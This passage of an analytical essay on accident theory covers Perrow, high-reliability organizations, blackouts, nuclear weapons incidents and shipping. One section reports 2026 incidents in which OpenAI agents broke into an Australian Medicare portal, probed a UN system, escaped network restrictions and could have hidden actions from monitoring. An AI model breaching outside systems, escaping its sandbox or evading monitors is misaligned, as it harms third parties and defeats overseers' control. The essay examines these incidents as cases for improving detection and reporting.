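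The people responsible for safety had the same difficulty. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) describes conflicting estimates of close encounters and the lack of a standard definition of one. Various groups held the data, and many had little idea what the others knew. Tracking data showed that 49 percent of the helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. But the Army had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and its reporting system contained no reports of near misses around the airport.

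The NTSB thought poor safety culture was partly responsible for the collision. Price reports that employees in the FAA's air traffic organization feared retaliation for raising safety issues. The FAA had a formal safety management system of the recommended kind, but the system did not identify and reduce the risk of a collision at this airport. But people did speak up. They filed more than 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters, and a local working group proposed changes to Route 4 that the FAA did not adopt.

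A better culture would have helped mainly by getting somebody to move the route. The NTSB's recommendations addressed the route first and culture later. Six weeks after the accident, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations that the FAA close part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were using the runway it crossed, and find another path for the helicopters. The FAA removed that part of the route from its charts within days. The NTSB's later recommendations included an independent review of the air traffic organization's safety culture and better separation between helicopter routes and airport approaches.

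Closing one route did not keep all aircraft apart. FOX 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport* reports that on May 1, 2025, an Army helicopter heading for the Pentagon and a Republic Airways flight came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other. The controller told the airliner's crew to abandon the landing and go around.

The collision does not fit neatly into Perrow's categories. A late change of runway, a poor radio signal, altimeter errors and an overloaded controller combined in a way that no one involved understood at the time, which resembles a system accident. But the working group and the NTSB had foreseen the central danger, a helicopter meeting an airliner near the airport. The collision is better evidence for Leveson's account of air traffic control. Designed separation explains most of the system's safety, and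 the collision happened where there was almost no such separation. Culture helps to explain why this flaw remained for so long.

### The utility and the 2003 blackout

The power grid is the most promising of the three cases for testing Perrow's theory, because the physics of electricity makes tight coupling hard to avoid. Operators have to match supply and demand continuously, and if a line or power station fails, the electricity immediately takes other routes. A failure can overload equipment hundreds of miles away before anyone knows what happened.

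The Berkeley group's published account of Pacific Gas & Electric is much less detailed than its account of the carriers. In their 1987 article, Rochlin and colleagues said that electrical utilities, like air traffic control, emphasized long training, careful selection, stable teams and accumulated experience. They gave no failure rate for Pacific Gas & Electric, so readers cannot tell from the article whether it was more reliable than other utilities, let alone whether its culture was the reason.

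On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern and midwestern United States and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power. The joint American and Canadian inquiry traced the start of the blackout to Ohio, where power lines sagged into trees that the local utility had not cut back far enough. The alarm software in the utility's control room had stopped working without the operators knowing. The operators had about an hour between the loss of the first of these lines and the start of the wider collapse, which took only a few minutes.

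The utility could have prevented this accident if it had trimmed its trees and its operators had wondered why their alarms were so quiet, so the early stage supports the case for high-reliability practices. But once the failure began to spread across the region, even excellent operators had no time to stop it, and those last few minutes support Perrow's argument.

### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Representatives of the Spanish and Portuguese operators took part, but specialists from Austria and Hungary led the work. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

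Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth through a grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it and push the voltage up. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring the voltage down.

The voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30 that morning, and power had been oscillating across the grid. The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure and damped the oscillations. This also reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range. The voltage had sometimes been low during the oscillations, so operators had to disconnect some of the shunt reactors. Reconnecting them manually took time, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was in use.

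The generators did not compensate. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less when they produced less. Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but some did not follow the requirements closely and faced no penalty. Spain also allowed voltages up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little margin before generators disconnected to avoid damage.

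The final sequence took 24 seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

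Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The three large losses totaled about 2,000 megawatts. According to Digital Substation, Spain alone lost 25,638 megawatts of demand, so losing generators that supplied about 8 percent of that amount was enough to bring down the rest.

The grid had an automatic defense suited to the kind of collapse engineers had expected. It cut off groups of customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. The defense worked, but it could not stop the blackout because the problem was too much voltage, and cutting off customers tends to raise voltage by reducing the load on the lines.

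The blackout of 28 April 2025 is closer to a system accident than anything in the records of carriers or air traffic control. Generators disconnected to protect themselves, operators damped an oscillation, and together these sensible actions helped cause the collapse. Damian Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, called it "a perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026), and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* also emphasizes that many factors interacted. But some factors were ordinary failures to meet requirements. Many generators had protective settings that did not match the rules or the needs of the grid, and better enforcement might have prevented some disconnections.

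More alert operators could have acted in the two hours before 12:32, for example by reconnecting more of the reactors, if they had recognized the danger, but they could have done very little in the last 24 seconds. The disconnection of the lines to France stopped the failure from spreading. A small area near the border lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe's grid suffered no disturbance.

These blackouts weaken the idea that grid operators in general have overcome complexity and tight coupling, though they do not show that the Berkeley researchers were wrong about Pacific Gas & Electric, which was not responsible for either. A grid can run for decades without a major blackout because engineers understand its usual problems and have built in reserves and automatic defenses for them, but that understanding can go out of date. Spain had added a great deal of wind and solar power, but many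 of those plants still did nothing to steady the voltage. The remedies, which the panel considered already technically feasible, include having generators respond automatically to voltage changes and updating the automatic defenses to deal with rapid voltage rises.

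## Learning from error when the worst error is a catastrophe

Engineers learned useful lessons from the blackout in Spain and Portugal because the power came back and experts could study how the voltage had risen. High-reliability theorists expect organizations to improve through this kind of trial and error, and to use drills and simulations to prepare for errors that would be catastrophic. Sagan, following Perrow, doubted that organizations with the most dangerous technologies learn nearly as well as these theorists expect.

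### Six steps from an error to a lasting change

Trial-and-error learning is a loop of six steps. It can fail at any step, and it starts again when the changed system produces new errors.

- An event happens and leaves someone able to learn from it. A nuclear war could not serve as a trial in this sense.
- Somebody detects the event. This is harder when nothing visibly goes wrong, as when an idle backup stays broken for months.
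- The people who know about the event report it honestly to someone who can act. They may keep quiet if they expect punishment, which is why Reason wanted a just culture.
- Investigators diagnose the cause correctly. Perrow complained, in a passage reprinted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on that sociologist's work, that inquiries "examine only systems that failed". They may therefore blame a feature that many safe systems share.
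- The organization changes something. Babcock & Wilcox had a correct warning about its relief valves before Three Mile Island but did not act on it.
- The change survives after the people who remember the event have left. Norwegian railways dropped their double check on departure signals and decided to restore it only after a disastrous collision.

If an event has happened and each of the other five steps independently succeeds 80 percent of the time, only 33 percent of events lead to a lasting improvement (0.8^5). Perfect reporting would raise that to 41 percent, so an organization can report errors very well and still learn from fewer than half of them.

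People can miss warning signs for years. Turner studied three major disasters and found that each had an "incubation period", in which events that contradicted people's beliefs about the hazard accumulated unnoticed. The reasons he gave included rigid beliefs, a habit of dismissing complaints from outsiders, and "decoy" problems that distract people from a larger one. The closed emergency valves at Three Mile Island were such a decoy.

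### How little a clean record proves

When accidents are rare, an organization may try to learn from their absence. Suppose a system has completed *n* runs without an accident, and each run has the same independent chance *p* of one. The probability of this clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest accident rate compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence. For large *n*, this rate is close to 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

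| Runs without an accident | Highest compatible accident rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A thousand runs without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of three in a thousand. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 plant-years, 400 nuclear plants would have to run for 75 years without a serious accident. By then their owners would have replaced the staff and much of the equipment, so the early years would provide little evidence about the safety of the current plants.

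Finding out whether a reform has worked is just as hard. If the 400 plants can expect four accidents in a decade and a new safety program has no effect, they still have a 24 percent chance of two or fewer in the next decade, which would make the program seem to have worked. If the program halves the rate, there is still a 14 percent chance of four or more accidents, and it will look like a failure.

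Organizations therefore study smaller events, which are far more common. That helps only if the small events have the same causes as the large ones. For example, managers at a nuclear plant can eliminate falls from ladders without learning anything about the plant's relief valves.

### What Sagan found in the archives

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because one accidental detonation could destroy a city and might start a war. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan asked whether good management explained this record. He obtained declassified military documents, including unit histories, and interviewed officers who had served in those units. Many of the documents came from the Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles. He considered the command a hard test for Perrow's theory because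 it had the money, discipline, backups and constant training that high-reliability theorists recommend.

Several of the incidents he described happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of October 25, 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at airfields in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signaled nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots thought war had begun, because their commanders had told them there would be no drills. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

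Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Staff at the warning headquarters waited for the predicted moment of impact, and nothing happened. A satellite had come over the horizon just as the operators were running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba.

On January 21, 1968, fire broke out on a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule, Greenland, and the crew bailed out. The bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the American base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

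The aircraft was at Thule to provide redundancy. The base had a radar that would give early warning of a Soviet missile attack, and the command kept a bomber circling nearby. If contact with the base were lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or only the communications had failed. But the bomber also created a new common cause of failure. Sagan pointed out that a crash onto the base, or an accidental detonation, could have knocked out the radar, the communications and the bomber crew together. Officers in the United States would then have seen exactly what they expected to see in a Soviet attack.

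American forces went on alert again in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war. Mechanics repairing an alarm at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan set it off by accident. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the duty officer called them back.

None of these errors led to a nuclear explosion, so in principle the military could have learned from them with little harm done. Sagan found that it often did not. Secrecy kept units from hearing about one another's mistakes. Commands competed for missions and money, so each had a reason to hide its problems from the others. People who reported an error risked being blamed for it, and their superiors found it easier to fault an operator than a procedure they had approved themselves. Secrecy and rivalry mainly blocked the reporting step of the loop, while blame damaged both reporting and diagnosis.

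The Moorestown error also recurred in another form in November 1979, when simulated data of a Soviet attack again reached the live screens at the warning headquarters. The military then built a separate facility for such tests. This decoupled testing from the live warning system, a safeguard that does not depend on anyone remembering the lesson.

### The case that the defenses worked

The same incidents support a more favorable reading, that no weapon detonated because the defenses worked. The officer at Volk Field stopped the interceptors. The staff who received the Moorestown report did not act on it. Engineers had designed the bombs that fell at Thule so that a fire or crash would be very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion. The military also learned from the crash and stopped flying routine alert missions with nuclear weapons on board. High-reliability theorists expect a good organization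 to catch errors in this way.

The record of nuclear weapons accidents is too short to establish how likely a detonation is. A 1981 Defense Department list contains 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. That result is compatible with a chance of detonation of up to 9 percent in each accident. Even this overstates the evidence, because some of the weapons lacked the nuclear material needed for a nuclear detonation.

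An organization can learn more by asking how many defenses were left when an accident stopped short of catastrophe. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, one of its bombs went through most of the steps toward detonation as it fell. An engineer at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. The defenses worked, but an organization that recorded the event only as a success would have had no reason to replace the switch.

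Sagan showed that dangerous errors were more common than the clean record suggested and that the military learned from them poorly, but not that a detonation was bound to happen. He collected incidents from archives, and nobody has counted the alerts and flights on which nothing went wrong, so we cannot calculate an incident rate from his evidence.

### Near misses that reassure

Even when secrecy and blame don't hide a near miss, people can still draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, some of whom worked at NASA, to judge the manager of an uncrewed space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants judged the manager by the outcome, rating the lucky manager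 about as highly as the successful one and higher than the one whose mission failed.

A near miss can make people more cautious instead of complacent. Tinsley and Dillon later ran experiments with Matthew Cronin about risks such as hurricanes, published as *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). People became less willing to protect themselves when a past storm looked like a disaster that had not happened, but more willing when the description emphasized how close the harm had come.

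These experiments used short written scenarios, and a professional investigator with weeks to examine an event may do better. Treating a near miss as good news can also be reasonable if a barrier stopped the accident and engineers have grounds to think it would do so again, but it is a mistake if only chance stopped the accident. An organization with 100 near misses, each with a 1 percent chance of becoming a disaster, has a 37 percent chance of avoiding disaster every time. If it does, those near misses will seem to show its managers that the system is safe.

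A safety culture can address this problem with fairly little effort. Managers can ask of every near miss what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong, and grade events by the defenses that remained rather than the damage done. This changes how people interpret near misses without requiring anyone to feel more anxious.

### Accidents that teach and accidents that don't

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argues that even a thorough and honest inquiry may find little to learn from a system accident. Engineers learn nothing new about valves from one that sticks, and a combination of failures with billion-to-one odds will almost certainly never recur. Preventing that exact combination would leave countless others possible. In Downer's view, the only lesson is a general one, that complex, tightly coupled systems have such accidents.

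He contrasts them with what he calls epistemic accidents, which happen because engineers held a well-founded belief that turned out to be false. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on April 28, 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft.

Boeing had designed the aluminum skin to fail safely. Straps divided it into panels ten inches square, so a tear would stop at the edge of a panel and let the air out gradually. The design could tolerate cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that tiny cracks formed around the rivets, but they believed none could grow to 40 inches between two inspections. They based this belief on extensive laboratory work and decades of experience with aluminum aircraft. On Flight 243, a row of tiny cracks along a line of rivets suddenly joined into one long crack,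 which the straps could not stop.

Downer compares the two kinds of accident on five points:

| | System accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone predict it? | No | No |
| Where is it more likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Is it likely to recur? | No | Yes |
| Does it challenge engineers' theories? | Rarely | Yes |
| Does it teach a useful lesson? | Hardly | Yes |

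An epistemic accident can recur because every aircraft designed on the same false belief has the same weakness. Correcting the belief therefore protects all of them.

Perrow would classify Flight 243 as a component failure accident, since one major part failed from a known cause. On his theory, rigorous testing and inspection should prevent such accidents. Downer's argument therefore implies that safety culture is more limited than Perrow thought, because careful people who follow the best available theory can still be wrong about a single part. The official investigators blamed deficient maintenance by the airline. Downer replies that close inspection makes almost any maintenance program look messy, and that the airline faced few sanctions, if any. The two diagnoses call for different remedies, but both may be partly right, because better inspections might have found the cracks in time even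 though nobody understood how fast they could join.

Downer's claim that system accidents teach almost nothing is too strong. The complete sequence at Three Mile Island may never recur, but its most important part had already happened at Davis-Besse. Downer argues that the repeated accidents in Perrow's book were not really system accidents, which makes his claim true largely by definition. Engineers also learned a general lesson from Three Mile Island, because the looser coupling they introduced afterwards protects against many combinations of failures that nobody has listed.

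### The Medicare files

Developers of advanced AI have one advantage over the people who guarded nuclear weapons: they can observe small errors in great numbers. They test their models as AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, and a large company may run billions of these tests. A one-in-a-million event would then happen thousands of times, but developers can learn only from the events they notice.

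OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, missed one in June 2026. It had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents the government later tabled in parliament:

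| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |

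The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The company said it found no evidence of access to patient records. The harm was therefore small, which made the incident the most useful kind of error to learn from.

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to detect the June breach. It found the breach during a broad review of its models' activity, which it began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. If it had noticed the breach at once, it would have had several weeks' warning that its agents might break into outside systems. It did have some other warning, because staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Australian government's systems also missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said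 that investigators would examine why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

OpenAI took another four weeks to send the report, which went to an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days later. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes a statement about a different episode, in which OpenAI said that its disclosure practices had to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behavior by AI. OpenAI had to decide for itself whom to tell and when, without the set form and deadline that a pilot has for reporting a broken rule.

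Albanese was right to criticize the delay, but OpenAI also reported a breach that Australia had not noticed and might never have found. If governments punish such reports more harshly than silence, they will recreate the incentive that Sagan found in the nuclear forces. A legal deadline for reporting, with leniency for companies that meet it, would avoid much of this problem.

Companies should not have to find every error themselves. An outside security researcher, Rowan Howard-Jones, found that agents linked to OpenAI had probed a United Nations statistics system more than 16,000 times between April and June, according to Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026). Turner had listed the neglect of outsiders among the reasons warnings go unnoticed.

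### The incident of September 20

The second case tests the later steps of the loop, because OpenAI had made changes over the summer. It isolated its test environments more strictly, tightened network restrictions and extended its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Under the new procedures, monitoring software was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that staff were to pause the run immediately if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

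On September 20, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post without internet access. When its searches failed, it got around the network restrictions indirectly and questioned a public chatbot. The software raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. But an automatic stop failed, and staff did not end the run until about two and a half hours after the alert. Origo explains that it had not been clear whether staff were supposed to stop it by hand.

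Detection had improved from weeks to minutes. But the rule about pausing had not yet become a practice that staff could follow under pressure, so the change was decided on but not carried out. The remedy is to make the automatic stop work and to train people to use the manual one without waiting for permission.

In a later review, OpenAI found that agents had reached outside services by similar routes before, and that the software had rated some of these events as less serious than it should have. According to Mediafax, an agent's failure to find the information it was looking for had sometimes counted as a sign that it had failed to get out. This is the error Dillon and Tinsley observed. The barrier was judged by the outcome of the search, even though an agent that got out and found nothing useful had still shown that the barrier was open.

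OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes a company statement that this argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident was closer to a preventable failure of detection and diagnosis than to a surprise about how AI works. The immediate cause was a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and earlier events had already contradicted the assumption. The incident still resembles an epistemic accident, which Downer expects in highly innovative fields, because a false assumption was at the center of the safety argument.

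Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the summer's changes were insufficient. They did not prevent every escape, but one known escape cannot show whether escapes had become rarer, because OpenAI has not published how many comparable runs it made before and after the changes. The company expects more trial and error. It said it would probably have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

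OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which should close the route the agent used. It also had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, and fixed the further flaws this exposed before training resumed on October 1. Such tests are the best substitute for real accidents, because they produce the event deliberately and under observation. But like Perrow's nuclear simulators, they cover only what the testers, human or AI, think of trying.

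Outside checks are still incomplete. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that one weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

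Hidden actions weaken the evidence from a clean record. The rule of three assumes that someone notices every accident. If monitoring catches only half of all escapes, 1,000 runs without an alert are compatible with as many as 6 escapes per 1,000 instead of 3. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, but OpenAI does not plan to resume training the model involved in September. It will start a new run with additional safety measures, and will then have to establish how often the new model tries to escape.

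## Power, blame on operators and systems that induce error

After an organization finds and understands an error, it still has to change something, and the change usually takes somebody's time or money. The third part of Perrow's case is about who decides whether to make that change, and who has the most influence after an accident over what counts as its cause.

### Why ships run aground

Perrow gave marine accidents the longest chapter of his 1984 book, as the Nautical Institute points out. He called shipping an error-inducing system, meaning that its incentives and structure make operator error likely. He needed this separate idea because he had put marine transport on the linear side of his grid, so complexity alone could not explain why ships kept running aground and colliding.

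One of his cases is the tanker Torrey Canyon, which was carrying 100,000 tons of oil to a British Petroleum terminal in Wales in 1967. The company's agent had told the captain that if he missed the next high water, he would have to wait five days for another. The captain also wanted to arrive four hours early so he could pump oil between tanks to raise the deepest part of the hull by two inches. He took a passage through the Scilly Islands, which saved about six hours. He was going at full speed, and fishing boats prevented him from turning when he wanted to. When he finally ordered a hard left turn, the ship didn't respond because he had forgotten to switch the steering from automatic to manual, and it struck the rocks.

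The captain made mistakes, and *Normal Accidents* concedes that nobody knows why he made some of them. But Perrow argues that the schedule put the ship closer to the rocks and left less time to correct an error, so a lapse that would have been harmless in open water caused a disaster.

The captain's authority is another source of error. On the bridge of a large ship, the officer of the watch has most of the radio and chart information, the local pilot knows the port, and the helmsman sees the rudder angle. National Academies Press' *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting* explains that nobody has all this information continuously, yet the traditional hierarchy rests on the assumption that the captain's decisions are always correct. The hierarchy makes it easy to pass down orders but provides no established way for others on the bridge to warn the captain.

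An order to change engine speed may pass from the pilot through the captain and the mate to the engineer. Suppose each order involves five steps, people get one step in 1,000 wrong, and a passage into port requires 40 orders. The chance of at least one error during the passage is then 18 percent. If colleagues catch nine errors in ten, the chance that one gets through falls to about 2 percent, but a crew afraid to question the captain loses much of this protection.

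Owners also save money on crews. Hetherington, Flin and Mearns (2006), in *Safety in shipping*, report that the average cargo ship had carried 40 to 50 people some 25 years earlier, while some very large tankers now carried 22. Unloading a 300,000-ton tanker takes about 44 hours, and the chief officer must be present throughout. In a union survey of 563 seafarers, half said they worked more than 85 hours a week.

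Insuring a ship and its cargo can weaken the owner's reasons to spend more on safety, because the owner loses less from a wreck. Insurers could counter this by charging careless owners more. Perrow acknowledged that insurers had historically done a great deal to prevent accidents, but by 1999 he thought the largest reinsurers, which insure other insurers, were making so much money from trading currencies that it was profitable to insure more property simply to collect the premiums. Allianz's *Shipping safety*, however, describes the quality of the crew and the owner's safety culture as increasingly important in judging risk.

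Shipping regulation is weak because shipowners can choose their regulator. A ship is subject to the rules of the country whose flag it flies, and the world's fleet sails under more than 150 flags. A country that tightens its rules may lose ships to one that doesn't.

The victims have little influence over any of this. A plane crash kills an airline's customers and frightens others away, but a shipwreck mostly harms the crew and people on the coast, who are not the shipping company's customers. Some damage has no human victims to complain. Two years before the Exxon Valdez spill, the tanker Stuyvesant leaked about a million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Alaska. *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (Dekker and Nyce, 2013) reports that the spill went largely unnoticed because the oil never reached the shore.

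Perrow's account explains why shipping produces errors, but it may make improvement look harder than it is. Hetherington and colleagues describe the industry's safety record as fairly good and report that collisions and groundings had declined in American waters, a decline the Coast Guard attributed to better navigation aids. Perrow had warned that safer equipment can encourage people to take more risks, as when better skis and smoother slopes attract more beginners. The navigation aids seem to have reduced accidents anyway, without much change in who held power.

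### What a share of operator error measures

Safety experts often say that human error causes about 80 percent of accidents at sea. Wróbel (2021), in *Searching for the origins of the myth*, disputes that figure, and published estimates vary enormously. All but the last row of this table come from Hetherington and colleagues:

| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Accidents in port that cite human factors | 16% |
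| Accidents reported to the US Coast Guard with human error as the primary cause | 43% |
| New Zealand shipping incidents that cite human factors | 49% |
| Marine casualties due at least partly to human error, according to a Coast Guard report | 75–96% |
| Value of marine liability claims with human error as a primary factor (Allianz) | 75% |

These figures differ mainly because they measure different things. For example, a Dutch study of 100 accidents, also described by Hetherington and colleagues, identified 2,250 causes. Human errors made up 345 of these causes, or 15 percent, but at least one human error occurred in 96 of the 100 accidents.

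The higher figure is also close to what chance would produce. The average accident in the study had 22.5 causes. If each cause had a 15 percent chance of being a human error, about 97 percent of accidents would include at least one. An investigator who looks for enough causes will therefore find human error in almost every accident, whether or not it was the most important factor.

Human error's share of accidents can rise even when crews do not get any worse. Suppose a fleet has 50 accidents a year from technical faults and 50 from human error. If better equipment prevents 40 of the technical accidents and nothing else changes, human error's share rises from 50 to 83 percent.

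Perrow distrusted such figures for another reason. A slide published by USENIX, a computing association, summarizes his view that inquiries blame operators in 60 to 80 percent of cases, although operators work with missing or wrong information. In a passage quoted by Dekker and Nyce, he explained that a finding of faulty design would mean expensive shutdowns and repairs, while a finding of bad management would threaten the people in charge. Inquiries tend to stop at operator error because it avoids both.

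Dekker and Nyce give the example of two Boeing 737 crashes in which the aircraft suddenly rolled over shortly before landing. The manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pressed the wrong rudder pedal. The rudder's control units turned out to need a very expensive repair, and such crashes stopped after Boeing's customers had the units repaired.

American railroads are an older and much larger example. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* reports that coupling rail cars by hand killed about 16,000 workers and disabled 170,000 over seven years in the late nineteenth century. Managers blamed the deaths on worker error, but the government eventually outlawed coupling by hand. When thousands of people make the same fatal mistake, the task is more likely to be the cause than the workers are. *Book Review* draws the same conclusion about any industry that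 blames most of its accidents on operators.

Operators can still be at fault. But punishing an operator will not prevent the next accident if another competent person in the same position, with the same information and the same amount of sleep, would probably have done the same thing. By that standard, the captain of the Torrey Canyon has a weaker defense than the crew at Three Mile Island, because a more cautious captain could have slowed down. Perrow's suspicion of operator error as an explanation is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't justify assuming in every case that the design is at fault.

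### Elites, Fukushima and the inspections at Institute

Perrow gave power more weight in his later work. Perrow (2011) wrote that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was typical of recent industrial disasters except in its size, and that it showed the danger of letting "high concentrations of energy, economic power, and political power" form. The concentration of energy determines how much harm an accident can do. Economic power lets a firm spend less on safety, and political power helps it resist a regulator that objects.

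His evidence about regulators comes from several countries. In Japan and India, the safety regulator was subordinate to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The United States separated the two functions in 1975, but political pressure on the regulator continued. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sharply increased its inspections after some embarrassing near misses. Senator Pete Domenici, who received large campaign donations from the industry, then threatened to halve the commission's budget, and it cut back its inspections.

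Perrow's favorite example was Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, which made the same chemical that had killed thousands of people in Bhopal. Shortly after the Bhopal disaster, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspected the plant and approved it. Within nine months, a leak put about 135 people in the hospital. OSHA returned, found "an accident waiting to happen," and imposed a trivial fine. Union Carbide promised to store only as much of the gas as it needed for production.

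The company soon went back to storing large amounts. Bayer later took over the plant, and in 2008 an explosion there killed two workers and threatened to release 4,000 gallons of the gas. A US Chemical Safety Board investigation again found conditions that made an accident likely. OSHA had apparently not noticed that the plant was exceeding the storage limit.

Hindsight affects judgments about regulators as well as operators. Perrow warned that people can find some failure by an agency after any accident, and inspectors who know that a plant has just leaked will look harder and find more. The change in OSHA's opinion is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. The storage limit is better evidence because anyone could have checked it before the accident by measuring what was in the tanks. A small inventory would also have limited the harm from an accident nobody had predicted.

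Private profit does not explain all of this. Perrow thought that Europe's mostly state-run nuclear plants appeared safer than private ones, but Chernobyl was state-run too. Dekker and Nyce mention the view of Valery Legasov, the Soviet chemist who investigated the accident, that it was the culmination of the way the Soviet economy had been run for decades. A ministry with a production target can ignore warnings as easily as a company can, and nobody outside Union Carbide or the Soviet ministry could make them stop.

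### Silbey's critique of safety culture

If those in power shape the explanation of an accident, they may also find it convenient to blame "poor safety culture". Silbey argues that talk of safety culture conceals conflicts of interest inside organizations and often places responsibility on the workers with the least authority.

In Silbey's account, industrial countries gradually stopped treating accidents as purely individual faults from the mid-nineteenth century. Workers' compensation, labor unions, lawsuits and government regulation spread the costs of accidents over employers and society, which gave powerful organizations a financial reason to prevent losses. American fire insurers, for example, set up Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. From the 1980s, governments weakened much of this system in favor of markets and individual responsibility, and interest in safety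 culture grew over the same period. She connects this interest with "responsibilization," the practice of getting individuals to accept responsibility for risks that institutions used to share.

She claims only an affinity between these two trends, not that one caused the other. The timing fits her claim, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people began to talk about safety culture because of Chernobyl. Her case therefore depends on how organizations use the term.

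One of Silbey's examples is the 1988 collision near Clapham Junction in London, which killed 35 people. The judge who led the inquiry called for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime. Silbey complains that he aimed these proposals for improving safety culture at the laborers and not at management. But laborers do not set recruitment policy, and managers can reduce overtime by hiring more people, so the proposals placed more of the burden on management than she suggests.

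Dekker and Nyce discuss an analysis of the space shuttle accidents that first described problems throughout NASA, including overconfidence in numerical data and lost institutional knowledge. It then recommended that engineers take more personal responsibility and risk losing their licenses if they failed to prevent harm. Engineers who raised an alarm might still be overruled, yet they would face the penalty.

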